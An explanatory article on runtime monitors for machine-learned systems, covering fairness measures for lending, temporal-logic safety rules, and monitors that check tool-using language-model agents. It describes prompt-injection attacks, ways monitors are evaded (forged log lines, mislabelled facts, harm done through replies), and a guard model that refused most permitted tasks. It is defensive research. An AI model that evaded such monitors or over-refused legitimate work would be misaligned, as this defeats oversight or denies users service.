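# Runtime Monitoring of AI Systems Against Safety and Fairness Specifications, and Its Use to Trigger Retraining

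## What a runtime monitor does

Runtime monitoring means checking a computer system against a written requirement while the system is in use. A program called a monitor reads the system's events one by one and gives a verdict on the requirement after each. Engineers first built monitors for ordinary software and now also use them for machine-learned systems, whose behaviour nobody can work out by reading the code.

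Suppose a bank uses a learned model to decide on loans. Applications arrive one at a time, and the model grants or refuses each one based on attributes such as credit score and age. Much later, some borrowers have repaid and others have defaulted. The applicants fall into two groups, A and B, by ethnicity or another sensitive attribute. An auditor who has no access to the model, and sees only the stream of applicants and decisions, wants to establish whether the bank treats the two groups alike and how certain that conclusion is. *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) presents monitors for this situation, and later sections use its version of the lending problem.

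### Traces, specifications and verdicts

An event is any recorded observation about the system, such as "applicant from group A" or "loan granted". The trace is the sequence of events so far. *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, by Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, notes that the choice of events limits what anyone can check later. If the bank's log leaves out credit scores, no monitor can check whether two applicants with the same score got the same answer.

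A specification is a requirement written as a formula that a program can evaluate on a trace. For example, "the approval rates of the two groups differ by at most 0.1" and "the bank never grants a loan before checking the applicant's identity" can both be written as formulas. "Treat applicants fairly" is too vague, because it leaves open which traces comply. Rules about the order of events, like the identity check, are usually written in temporal logic, which the next section explains.

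The monitor outputs a verdict. Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, argue that a plain yes or no is misleading while the trace is still growing. If a bank must check each borrower's identity before making a loan, and has done so until now, the verdict is "undecided" because the next loan could break the rule. A single unchecked loan permanently changes the verdict to "violated". Some rules can also be permanently "satisfied". For example, if a rule forbids loans before the system has loaded the day's interest rates, it is satisfied once the rates load before the first loan, and no later event can change that. For a measured quantity such as a gap in approval rates, the verdict is an interval with a stated probability of error.

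### From Java programs to learned models

Runtime monitoring came out of software verification. Around 2000, Klaus Havelund, of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and his co-author Grigore Roşu began working on it after work on a tool that explored the possible executions of Java programs. They wanted a method between full verification and ordinary testing. Their first system, Java PathExplorer, checked running programs against temporal-logic formulas and searched for deadlocks, in which parts of a program wait for each other forever. A workshop founded in 2001 gave the research community its name, runtime verification. A monitor still analyses single executions, so it can handle large systems but gives no information about executions that never happened.

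Most early monitors were finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states. An automaton can detect that a loan came before an identity check, but it cannot compare two approval rates over a stream of unlimited length, because that requires counting. The fairness monitors of Henzinger and colleagues therefore store counts in integer variables and do arithmetic on them. An earlier framework by Albarghouthi and Vinitsky (2019) monitored the fairness of programs that make one-off decisions on samples from a fixed population.

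*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes a monitor for systems made of several language models. It searches the record of completed operations for conflicts, such as one agent reading the same item twice and getting two different values. The paper includes a machine-checked proof that the monitor matches its own specification. Most deployed monitoring tools lack such a proof, so an operator who acts on their verdicts is trusting the monitor's code as well as its formula. The usual remedy is to generate the monitor automatically from the specification, which removes one source of human error.

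### Proofs, tests and dashboards

Static verification means trying to prove, before release, that every possible run of a system satisfies a property. In model checking, its automatic form, a program works through all the states that a model of the system can reach. Someone has to supply that model, and it often has too many states for a computer to handle. A monitor checks whether one observed trace satisfies the property. This is much easier and works even when the system's internals are unknown, but the result applies only to that trace.

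Sometimes the observed trace is what matters. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability 0.9 and one that lands tails with probability 0.9. Someone picks a coin at random and tosses it forever. Averaged over both coins, the probability of heads minus the probability of tails is zero, yet each run has a bias of 0.8 towards either heads or tails. An analyst who computed the average in advance would judge the process fair, but a monitor counting heads would soon detect the bias.

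Testing resembles monitoring more closely, since it also examines particular runs, but a tester chooses the inputs and stops before release. A test on last year's applications supports conclusions about applicants like last year's. Naveed, Grundy and colleagues note in *Towards Runtime Monitoring for Responsible Machine Learning using Model-driven Engineering* that existing models lost much of their predictive accuracy when the COVID-19 pandemic changed how people behaved. A monitor checks whatever inputs the system receives in use, which Leucker and Schallhart call "testing forever". If no applicant of a certain kind ever applies, monitoring can't show how the bank would treat one, a gap that a good test suite avoids by including such cases.

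A dashboard that plots a model's accuracy week by week also runs on live data, but it usually lacks a requirement precise enough to be violated. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, reviewed 136 academic and industry works and found that tools for tracking accuracy and drift (changes in the data a model receives) were far more mature than tools for fairness and similar concerns. Naveed's group had earlier built a prototype monitor. In their example, it checks a model that classifies incomes, computes the gap in the rate of favourable predictions between men and women once a day, and emails an engineer if the gap exceeds 0.1. This is a proper specification, but the threshold makes no allowance for chance. On a day with ten men and ten women, changing a single prediction would move the gap by 0.1.

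### Four measures of group fairness

"Treating the groups alike" has several precise meanings, and the same decisions can satisfy one and violate another. The table below shows 200 invented applicants and whether each would have repaid, which no real bank knows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Would repay, and got a loan | 48 | 32 |
| Would default | 40 | 60 |
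| Would default, and got a loan | 12 | 12 |
| All loans granted | 60 | 44 |

Demographic parity requires the two groups to receive loans at nearly equal rates. Here the rates are 60/100 for group A and 44/100 for group B, a gap of 0.16. Disparate impact is group B's rate divided by group A's, which should be close to 1 for a fair bank. Here it is 0.44/0.60, or about 0.73.

Equal opportunity compares lending rates only among people who would repay. The bank lends to 48 of 60 such people in group A and 32 of 40 in group B. Both rates are 0.8, so the gap is zero and the bank passes. Equalized odds also requires equal lending rates among people who would default. Those rates are 12/40 = 0.30 in group A and 12/60 = 0.20 in group B, so the gap is 0.10 and the bank fails.

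The demographic parity gap here arises largely because more people in group A would repay. Whether a bank should correct for that is a moral and legal question, and a monitor can only apply the measure it is given.

Disparate impact is also a legal doctrine, under which a lender can be liable for a policy with unequal effects even if the lender intended no discrimination. The doctrine's place in US credit law is in dispute. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the "effects test" from the federal regulation on equal credit in a final rule of April 22, 2026 (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). The rule took effect on July 21 (Husch Blackwell, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, 2026), and two civil-society organisations sued over it on October 29 (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). The courts' decision may change what the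 bank must do about the ratio of 0.73.

### What the monitor can see

Inputs and outputs are the easiest things to observe, because the bank already handles both. Demographic parity and disparate impact require only each applicant's group and the decision, but a bank that does not record the group cannot compute either measure.

Monitoring a system's internals is harder than observing it from outside. In a neural network, the internal quantities of interest are the activations, the numbers its units compute between input and output, and only someone with access to the running model can record them. Extracting internal data from any program means adding code to it, which engineers call instrumentation. This code slows the program and alters its timing. Bartocci and colleagues warn that in the worst case it creates bugs that disappear or change when someone tries to observe them. Recording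 only a sample of events reduces the burden but leaves gaps in the trace, which make the verdict less certain.

A monitor can run offline or online. An offline monitor analyses a stored log, which hardly disturbs the system but may reveal a violation long after the damage. An online monitor runs alongside the system, and in the strictest setup the system waits for it after every event. This wait can be short for fairness measures. The monitors of Henzinger and colleagues took less than a millisecond per event on a 2017 laptop.

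Later outcomes are the hardest to get. A website can record within seconds whether a visitor clicked a link, but a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repaid. The lender never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid, because they had no loan to repay. This makes equal opportunity hard to monitor, since it concerns everyone who would have repaid, including the applicants who were refused.

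Henzinger and colleagues get around the problem with Bayes' rule, which turns the unobservable probability into quantities that the monitor can estimate and one that somebody must supply:

P(loan | would repay) = P(repays | loan) × P(loan) ÷ P(would repay)

Each probability is calculated within one group. For group B in the table, 32 of the 44 borrowers repay, 44 of 100 applicants get loans, and 40 of 100 would repay. The formula correctly gives (32/44 × 0.44) ÷ 0.40 = 0.8. The monitor can get 32/44 and 0.44 by counting, but the 0.40 must be supplied from outside. If the bank wrongly believed that half of group B would repay, the result would fall to 0.64, and the monitor would report a gap of 0.16 where none exists. More data would not correct this error, because the bank's assumption causes it.

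### Estimates from a stream

Even when every input is correct, a rate counted on a finite trace is only an estimate of the true rate under the bank's policy. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, computed from the data by a method that captures the true value with at least a stated probability, often 95%.

A monitor estimating the unknown bias of a coin, for example, keeps two counters, one for tosses and one for heads. After 67 tosses with 36 heads, it estimates the probability of heads as 36/67, or about 0.54. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent observations strays from its true value, gives a margin of √(ln(2/δ) ÷ 2n), where n is the number of tosses and δ is the accepted probability of error. With n = 67 and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 0.17. The interval therefore runs from 0.37 to 0.70, which includes 0.5, so the coin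 may well be fair. Halving the margin takes four times as many tosses. This guarantee holds for a single check at a time fixed in advance. A monitor that may raise an alarm after any event needs a stronger guarantee, which the section on signalling unfairness develops.

Loan decisions have more structure than coin tosses, and a simple way to describe it is a Markov chain, a random process that moves between states, where the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. In the lending chain, the process restarts with each applicant, moves to "group A" or "group B", then to "granted" or "refused", and, if the loan is granted, to "repaid" or "defaulted". The probabilities of these moves are unknown, so the monitor estimates them by counting, for example, how often "granted" directly follows "group A".

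Counting relies on the assumption that the probabilities stay fixed. Henzinger and colleagues state that the decision-maker must not change over time, for instance through retraining. If an alarm leads the bank to retrain its model, the old counts describe the previous model, and the monitor has to start counting again.

### Warning and acting

The monitor described so far only issues a warning. The bank goes on lending, and a person decides what to do. Leucker and Schallhart likewise define runtime verification as the detection of violations and treat intervention as something built on top of it. The simplest addition is recovery code that runs whenever the verdict turns to "violated". A shield goes further and overrides individual decisions to keep the specification satisfied. Retraining the model is slower and changes how it makes all later decisions.

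A tool that changes a system's decisions usually needs more knowledge than one that only warns. Henzinger and colleagues have also built shields, which enforce fairness by altering an AI system's decisions. These shields need the exact probability distributions of the system's inputs and outputs, but the group's passive monitors do not. Mistakes also affect different people, since a false alarm from a passive monitor wastes an engineer's time, while a shield that intervenes wrongly can deny a loan to someone who should have received it.

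## Safety rules about sequences of events

Many safety requirements concern the order of events. Sending an email is harmless in itself, but it may be a leak if the sender opened a confidential file a minute earlier. Temporal logic, the usual language for such rules, adds words like "always", "until" and "since" to ordinary logic.

### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) treats a trace as a sequence of steps. At each step, basic statements called propositions, such as "the agent sends an outside message", are either true or false. Formulas combine propositions using "not", "and", "or" and "implies", along with operators that refer to other steps in the trace. The original operators refer to later steps, and past-time LTL adds operators that refer to earlier ones.

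| Operator | True at the current step if |
|---|---|
| next p | p is true at the following step |
| eventually p | p is true now or at some later step |
| always p | p is true now and at every later step |
| p until q | q is true now or later, and p is true at every step before that |
| previous p | p was true at the step before |
| once p | p is true now or was true at some earlier step |
| p since q | q is true now or was true earlier, and p has been true at every step after that |

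*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) gives the example "always stop at red lights", which becomes "always (red light implies stop)". The past-time operators suit monitors well because, at each step, the monitor has already seen everything before it and can immediately tell whether a statement about the past is true.

### One rule, six events

Consider a software agent with access to a company's files and email. After the agent reads a confidential file, it must not send a message outside the company unless a person has given approval since. In past-time LTL the rule is:

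always (send implies not ((not approve) since read))

The part "(not approve) since read" is true when the agent has read a confidential file and nobody has given approval after that. Call this situation an open read. The monitor does not need to store the trace to detect it, because the value at each step follows from the value one step earlier:

open read now = read now, or (open read before, and no approval now)

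One stored bit is enough for this. A second bit records whether the agent has ever broken the rule. Both start at 0, and the table shows their values after each of six events.

| Step | Event | Open read | Rule broken | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sends outside message | 0 | 0 | undecided |
| 2 | Reads confidential file | 1 | 0 | undecided |
| 3 | Person approves | 0 | 0 | undecided |
| 4 | Sends outside message | 0 | 0 | undecided |
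| 5 | Reads confidential file | 1 | 0 | undecided |
| 6 | Sends outside message | 1 | 1 | violated |

The agent sends a message at steps 1, 4 and 6, but only step 6 breaks the rule. The approval at step 3 cleared the bit and made step 4 acceptable, but it does not cover the second read, which came later. A looser rule, "a message after a confidential read requires an approval at some earlier point", would have allowed step 6. The monitor needs two bits of memory, however long the trace becomes.

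The same rule can also be written in a forward-looking form. After every confidential read, the agent must send no outside messages until an approval, or none at all if no approval comes. Alamdari and colleagues monitor such formulas by progression. After each event, their program rewrites the formula into what the rest of the trace must satisfy. After step 2, the formula is the original rule plus "no outside message until approval", and after step 3 it is just the original rule again. An engineer can read the current formula to see what the agent must still do or avoid.

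### Undecided verdicts and deadlines

An LTL formula is true or false of an infinite sequence, but a monitor has only a finite one, so it needs the verdict "undecided". Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart defined the three verdicts precisely in 2006. "Violated" means that every possible continuation of the trace breaks the rule, "satisfied" means that every continuation meets it, and "undecided" covers all other cases. A monitor can never return "satisfied" for an "always" rule like the agent's, so the best possible verdict is "undecided", which here means "not broken so far".

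For some rules, a monitor would output "undecided" forever. One example is "every request is eventually answered", or "always (request implies eventually answer)". If a request arrives at step 1 and a thousand steps pass without an answer, an answer at step 1,001 would still meet the rule, so no finite trace can violate it. No finite trace can satisfy it either, because another request may arrive later and go unanswered.

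Researchers call a property monitorable if finite traces can settle it, but they disagree about the exact definition. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) describes one version, in which a property is monitorable only if a monitor can reach a positive or a negative verdict after a finite trace. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) sorts several such classes of properties into a hierarchy. In practice, operators should check which verdicts are possible for each rule before relying on its monitor. For example, a monitor for "the agent eventually logs out" can report "satisfied" but never "violated", so it will not raise an alarm even if the agent never logs out.

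Adding a deadline fixes the rule about requests. If an answer must come within three steps, a request at step 1 with no answer at steps 2, 3 or 4 gives "violated" at step 4. The new rule is stricter than the old one, and someone has to choose the number of steps. If the monitor counts events as steps, it never reaches the deadline when the system stops producing events, so it needs a clock that supplies regular ticks. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) describes a related problem. Suppose a rule requires an approval within the last six events, and an engineer filters out routine diagnostic events to save work. Old approvals then look more recent than they are, and the monitor accepts some that it should reject.

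Instead of setting a deadline, a monitor can treat the end of an agent's session as the end of the trace, as in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026). An unanswered request counts as a violation that a later answer can undo, until the session closes and the violation becomes final. This works for a support chat that lasts ten minutes, but not for a service that never shuts down. A monitor can also assume something about the system, though its verdict is then only as reliable as the assumption. The monitor in *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025) assumes that the system behaves like a Markov chain of unknown size. It finds the chain most likely to have produced the trace, works out whether that chain satisfies the formula, and reports the answer with a confidence level.

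### From yes or no to a margin

Signal temporal logic (STL) applies the same operators to measured quantities such as distance or speed. Its formulas can also include time limits, such as "within ten seconds". Checking a trace against a formula gives a yes or no, and also a robustness value, which measures the margin by which the trace satisfies or violates the formula.

Suppose a delivery robot must always stay at least 2 metres from people, and its sensor reports distances of 5, 4, 2.5 and 1.8 metres. Subtracting the required 2 metres gives margins of 3, 2, 0.5 and −0.2. The robustness value of an "always" rule is the smallest margin, here −0.2, and that of an "eventually" rule is the largest. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. A positive result means the trace satisfies the formula, and a negative result means it does not.

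An operator can learn more from the number than from its sign alone. After the third reading the robot had still kept its distance, but its margin had shrunk from 3 to 0.5 in two steps, which is a reason to slow down before any violation occurs. The operator can also use the number to judge how much measurement error could change the verdict. If every reading is accurate to within 0.1 metres, the robot certainly came too close. If the sensor can be off by 0.3 metres, the true distance at the fourth reading may have been 2.1 metres, and the violation is uncertain.

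The smallest margin cannot rise as the trace grows, so for an "always" rule a negative value stays negative, while a positive value is provisional, much like "undecided". The value also doesn't show how long the margin stays at its lowest. A robot that dips to 1.8 metres for an instant scores the same as one that stays there for an hour. When a formula combines metres with degrees or litres, taking the smaller of two margins means little unless someone has first put them on a common scale.

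### Monitors for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, such as programs that send email, transfer money or delete files. The log of these calls is a trace. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (2025) checks agents' execution traces against LTL formulas. The main threat in this work is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in an email or web page and the model follows it as an instruction. The harm often comes from a sequence of actions, such as reading a planted message and then paying the account it names.

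Alamdari and colleagues compared two ways of checking an AI agent's log against safety rules. In the first, another language model reads the log and looks for violations. In the second, a language model only labels each event, and an LTL monitor checks the sequence. The agents delivered packages, cooked meals and ran science experiments in text-based simulations. Small models that labelled events for the monitor found violations more accurately than the largest models judging the logs alone. Giving the judges the correct facts for every step did not reliably improve their accuracy, so recognising events was not their only difficulty. However, the study took its correct answers from the same monitor with perfect labels, so a judge that read an English rule in another reasonable way would have been marked wrong.

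A controlled test removed most of that ambiguity. The judges read random lists of events and had to decide whether an event A was followed at some later point by an event B. Smaller models began to fail when the gap between the two reached about ten steps, and they did little better than guessing at longer gaps. The strongest models handled gaps of up to a thousand steps but declined in the same way on a more complicated rule. Newer models can probably handle longer gaps. A monitor that stores a few bits can handle a gap of any length with almost no computation.

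In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) place a monitor between the agent and its tools to refuse any call that breaks a rule. The rules use "previous", "once" and "since". They wrote the monitor in Lean 4, a programming language that supports computer-checked proofs, and proved that its output always matches the definition of the logic. In simulated customer service, agents without the monitor executed at least 33 forbidden calls that changed something, and agents with it executed none. The zero follows from the design, so the more useful finding is that agents completed 70.9% of tasks when each refusal came with an explanation, against 72.7% without the monitor, a difference that chance could explain.

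The monitor interfered with legitimate tasks much more on a second benchmark, which attacks agents with prompt injection. It reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. Sankar and colleagues had given the agents permission to read data but not to change it, so most tasks that required a change failed. In telecom, where legitimate tasks rarely required changes, agents completed about 75% of these tasks with or without the monitor.

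Xiao and colleagues report a better balance on a benchmark of written operating procedures for banks, hotels and similar businesses. Their monitor raised the share of forbidden tasks that the system correctly blocked from 32% to 98%, while success on permitted tasks fell from 91% to 90%. A second language model used as a guard also blocked 98%, but success on permitted tasks fell to 24% because it refused so much. The benchmark's procedures include explicit conditions and numerical limits, which makes them unusually easy to turn into formulas.

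### Replaying recorded attacks

These systems used rules that their designers had tailored to each task. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested how well five general rules would work. They fed published logs from two security benchmarks to monitors and ran no agents themselves. The main monitor was MonPoly, an existing tool whose temporal logic can also refer to clock times and to particular objects, as in "for every payee".

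The first benchmark, AgentDojo, has agents carry out banking, travel, messaging and office tasks, some of them under prompt injection. The main analysis used logs from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with 1,931 successful attacks and 123 runs without any attack. The second benchmark, STAC, has 483 chains of tool calls in which each call looks harmless on its own but the last step is harmful.

Each rule requires approval before one class of action. The five classes are deleting things, switching off protections, moving money, sending data out, and operating devices or changing settings. A program sorted the tools into these classes by keywords in their names. The table gives the results for these rules and for two narrower ones that Kekatos and colleagues tried on parts of AgentDojo.

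| Logs | Rule | Attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, all tasks | Five general rules | 70.1% | 29.3% |
| STAC | Five general rules | 71.8% | no harmless runs in the set |
| AgentDojo, banking | Approval before any transfer | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| AgentDojo, banking | Payee must appear in earlier account data | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| AgentDojo, office | Approval before any email or sharing | 42.5% | 15.2% |
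| AgentDojo, office | Recipient must appear in the directory | 39.2% | 10.9% |

Suppose an attack succeeds in 10 of every 1,000 runs and the other 990 resemble the harmless runs. A monitor using the five general rules would flag about 7 of the attacks and 290 of the other runs, so only about one alarm in 42 would point to an attack. About 0.4% of the runs without an alarm would contain an attack, compared with 1% of all runs. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the general rules can help people choose which runs to review but should not block actions automatically.

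Many of the false alarms occur because the AgentDojo logs contain no user approvals. Each run has only one user message, at the start, so the user cannot approve a later action. The condition "no earlier approval" is therefore always true, and the rules flag every risky action, giving the same verdicts as a list of keywords would. In τ-bench, another benchmark, a simulated user stays in the conversation, and 52.5% of 1,980 logs contain the user's permission before the agent changes anything. The logs also lack clock times, so Kekatos and colleagues could test timed rules only on logs they wrote themselves. In one of these, exporting data is acceptable 12 hours after consent but a violation 48 hours after.

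The narrower rules depend on what happened earlier in the run. In one pair of banking runs, the agent reads its inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the legitimate run, the payee appears among the past transactions, while in the attacked run, the account number appears only in the text of an email. A check of the final call alone cannot distinguish the two runs. The fall in false alarms from 44.0% to 24.0% is imprecise because it is based on only 25 harmless banking runs from GPT-4o. The payee rule also reduced false alarms in a larger set, removing 75 from 700 harmless banking runs across all the models in AgentDojo.

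Timing also matters, because an alarm can't prevent damage that has already happened. Of the successful AgentDojo attacks, 52.4% set off an alarm before the final harmful call, 17.7% set one off only at that call, and the rest set off none.

Rules tailored to their subject can do far better than general ones. On R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records labelled safe or unsafe by people, the five general rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. Xiao and colleagues' monitor caught 87.0% of the unsafe records, and 97.0% of its alarms were correct. They derived their rules from the benchmark's own list of risks, and their system can match patterns in text as well as tool names. The gap is probably due more to the rules than to the monitoring software.

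### Several monitors for one agent

No single specification language suits every requirement. Ferrando describes an agent that repairs faults in a computer system and then reports to an outside party. A temporal monitor checks that the agent has an approval and a recent backup before each repair. An ordinary program checks the report's destination and contents, checks that are awkward to write in temporal logic. When Ferrando removed either monitor, the other could not cover all the requirements. Ferrando's software therefore passes events to any number of monitors, gives each one only the data it needs, and combines their verdicts.

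Some requirements cannot be expressed in a given logic. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) considers a rule that a patient's record must never be able to reach an unauthorised computer. Checking this rule means finding out whether any chain of open connections, however long, leads from the record to such a computer. The paper shows that no single formula in MonPoly's logic can express this for networks of every size. An engineer could list all the routes through one fixed network, but the list would go out of date when the agent opened a new connection.

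The system uses separate monitors for space, time and the meaning of text. In one scenario, an agent plans a flight under the protective medical emblem, routes it across a front line, and then changes the notes on the cargo list to mention ammunition. Each action is acceptable alone, and only a system that combines the aircraft's position, the earlier grant of the emblem and the wording of the notes can refuse the crossing. With all three monitors, none of nine scripted attacks succeeded and the system refused none of nine harmless runs. With only one or two monitors, a substantial share of attacks succeeded. The same team wrote the rules, the attacks and the simulation, so the results show that the combination can work but give little evidence of how often it would.

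More monitors also need more configuration, and someone has to decide what happens when their results conflict. Requirements about rates, such as the gap in loan approvals, need another kind of monitor.

### Where the facts come from

Every formula in this section depends on propositions whose truth must be established separately. The two-bit monitor, for example, must be given whether a file is confidential, whether a message goes outside the company, and whether a person has approved. With conventional software, engineers can usually read such facts directly from the program. With a language-model agent, another fallible model may have to supply them as labels. Alamdari and colleagues prove that their monitor's "satisfied" and "violated" verdicts are correct if the labels are perfect. If a label is wrong, the monitor can evaluate the formula correctly and still give the wrong verdict on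 what the agent did.

In the six-event trace, if a classifier fails to detect the confidential file at step 5, the open-read bit stays at 0 and the monitor accepts the leak at step 6. The monitor's output is then indistinguishable from a correct verdict.

False labels have a different effect because the monitor stores them. Suppose the classifier wrongly marks 1% of ordinary files as confidential, with independent errors, and the agent reads 100 ordinary files between approvals. The chance of at least one false mark is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and a single false mark is enough to trigger a false alarm on the next legitimate message. A classifier with a low error rate per file can therefore cause frequent false alarms when a rule depends on many past files.

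One answer is to restrict rules to facts that trusted software records. The monitor could read a file's confidentiality from a tag set by the file's owner, and a message's destination from the address in the tool call. For example, Sankar and colleagues' monitor takes its facts from the company's database and its own record of earlier calls, never from text that a tool returns. A customer's confirmation covers one exact action and can be used only once. Ferrando similarly insists that a model's claim that someone approved an action is not evidence of approval.

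The restriction can miss attacks that do their harm through the agent's written reply, because they need no forbidden tool call. In customer service and travel, such attacks succeeded in 30.2% of episodes with the monitor of Sankar and colleagues, compared with 41.0% without it. Xiao and colleagues found that 82% of the attacks their monitor missed on AgentDojo involved no malicious tool call. Fallible judgement can also return when a customer's reply, such as "fine, go ahead", is turned into a confirmation record. The proof by Sankar and colleagues does not cover this step. They used a language model to simulate it in their customer-service experiments, and some of the resulting records were wrong.

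Even tool logs have to be interpreted. In the replay study by Kekatos and colleagues, the keyword program initially treated any tool name containing "ack", for "acknowledge", as an approval, which wrongly included unrelated Slack tools. After they corrected this, the program still put only 47 of 54 tool names in exactly the right class. The study's five rules flagged 26.0% of harmless AgentDojo runs, but the same rules flagged as many as 43.9% when the tools were sorted in other reasonable ways.

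An attacker can also forge the history that a monitor relies on. Kekatos and colleagues added a single line to the logs that made the attacker's account look like an entry in earlier account data. The payee rule then accepted 94% of the banking runs it had previously flagged, and the directory rule accepted 99% of the office runs. They stopped the forged lines from working by trusting a name only if a lookup made by the agent had returned it. Detection and false alarms on the original logs did not change, so tests on those logs alone would not have shown which version was safe. An attacker who controls the tool that answers the lookup could still get past the monitor.

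Events can go missing or arrive in the wrong order even without an attacker. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) provides a logic for working out which rules can still be checked reliably despite such faults. In the six-event example, receiving an event twice in a row doesn't change the verdicts. Losing the approval at step 3 produces a false alarm at step 4, and losing the read at step 5 hides the real violation. An operator who knows that a connection drops events can use this kind of analysis to work out which verdicts to distrust.

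When a rule needs a classifier, the verdict can show that it is uncertain. The medical-flight system of Kekatos and colleagues has the extra verdicts "presumably satisfied" and "presumably violated" for judgements based on a crude keyword search of the text. The operator chooses whether a presumed violation blocks the action or is referred to a person. These verdicts come with no error rate. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) aims for more precision, for robots that see the world only through cameras. Its monitor gives a lower bound on the robustness value at a chosen confidence level, without observing true positions. Setting it up requires recordings in which the true positions are known.

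The formula may also be wrong. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and identified the translation of ordinary language into formal specifications as the main bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. These figures may not carry over to temporal logic, but there too a monitor will enforce a mistranslated rule exactly as written. Sankar and colleagues, like Xiao and colleagues, had language models draft formulas and people review them.

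Even a correct formula, given correct facts, covers only the cases its author thought of. Lukina (2023), in *Combining Runtime Monitoring and Machine Learning with Human Feedback*, notes that monitors may fail to recognise anything beyond their specification. In the STAC logs, 136 of the 483 attacks ended in an action outside all five classes, such as changing a calendar or editing a spam filter, so the rules did not cover them.

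## Fairness requirements for groups and individuals

Demographic parity concerns proportions in a long stream of decisions, so no single loan decision can violate it. The same is true of the other measures of group fairness. Monitors for these measures need more memory than the few bits that suffice for a rule about the order of events.

### Rates and counters

A monitor with a fixed number of internal states cannot track a rate indefinitely. Suppose a monitor has 1,000 states, and the stream opens with a run of between 1 and 1,001 approved loan applicants from group A. At least two of the 1,001 possible run lengths must leave the monitor in the same state. Suppose these are 200 and 700, and that after either run the bank refuses 400 applicants from group A and then approves 640 of 1,000 from group B. Group A's approval rate is 200/600, or 0.33, after the shorter run and 700/1,100, or 0.64,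 after the longer one. The gap between the groups is about 0.3 in the first case and almost zero in the second, but the monitor gives the same verdict on both.

The monitors of Henzinger and colleagues solve this problem with integer variables called registers. For demographic parity, four registers are enough to count the applicants and the loans in each of the two groups. A real computer's registers are also finite, but a 64-bit register can count far more applicants than any bank will have.

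An agent that leaks a file has permanently broken a safety rule, but a fairness gap of 0.4 after ten applicants may shrink to 0.02 after a thousand. No finite number of decisions can determine a long-run rate exactly, so the fairness verdict is an interval. The next section explains how to calculate it.

### Arithmetic on probabilities

Henzinger and colleagues write fairness measures as formulas whose basic terms are probabilities. The term ρ(granted | A) is the probability that the lending chain moves from "group A" to "granted". A formula can add, subtract, multiply and divide such terms:

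demographic parity = ρ(granted | A) − ρ(granted | B)

disparate impact = ρ(granted | B) ÷ ρ(granted | A)

For the 200 invented applicants in the first section, the difference is 0.60 − 0.44 = 0.16 and the ratio is 0.44 ÷ 0.60 = 0.73. Henzinger and colleagues put group A in the numerator of the ratio, which gives 1.36, so anyone who sets a threshold for it needs to know which group is in the numerator.

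These terms cover only single steps of the chain. An extended version of the language allows any function that assigns a number to a short window of consecutive observations, as long as the number stays within known limits. The monitor slides the window along the trace and averages the results. Take this trace:

A, granted, B, refused, A, refused, A, granted, B, granted

The sequence contains nine windows of length two. Three begin with A, and two of those are "A, granted", so the estimate of ρ(granted | A) is 2/9 ÷ 3/9, or 2/3. The same calculation for group B gives 1/2, so the estimated gap is about 0.17.

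Window functions can also handle amounts of money. Suppose a college announces the exam mark it requires, and applicants can pay for private tuition to reach it. The social burden is the average amount that truly qualified students have to spend, and it should be close to zero. Let s be a function that returns a student's spending if the student is qualified and zero otherwise. Its average includes the unqualified students as zeros, so the formula divides by the share of students who are qualified:

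social burden = s ÷ ρ(qualified)

Suppose four qualified students spend €0, €100, €0 and €300, and one unqualified student spends €500. Since s counts only spending by qualified students, its average over all five is 400/5, or €80. Dividing by 0.8, the share of students who are qualified, gives €100, the average among the four. Henzinger and colleagues use the same pattern to compare the average salaries of newly hired men and women. Monitoring social burden requires data on which students are truly qualified, and the college holds its exam because it doesn't already have that information.

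A function with a longer window can compare applicants with each other. One such function covers ten events and returns 1 if two people from different groups with the same credit score got different decisions. Its average shows how often this happens among people who apply at almost the same time, but it excludes pairs who apply a month apart because they never appear in the same window.

### Fair on average, unfair in every run

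These formulas need a precise meaning, and the two coins from the first section, biased 0.9 towards heads and 0.9 towards tails, show why the obvious one fails. In one process, someone picks a coin at random before every toss. In the other, as before, someone picks a coin once and keeps it. The expected difference between heads and tails is the same in both:

0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1) + 0.5 × (0.1 − 0.9) = 0

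Any long run settles at about half heads, and so close to zero, if there is a new pick before every toss, but no long run comes close to zero if there is only a single pick.

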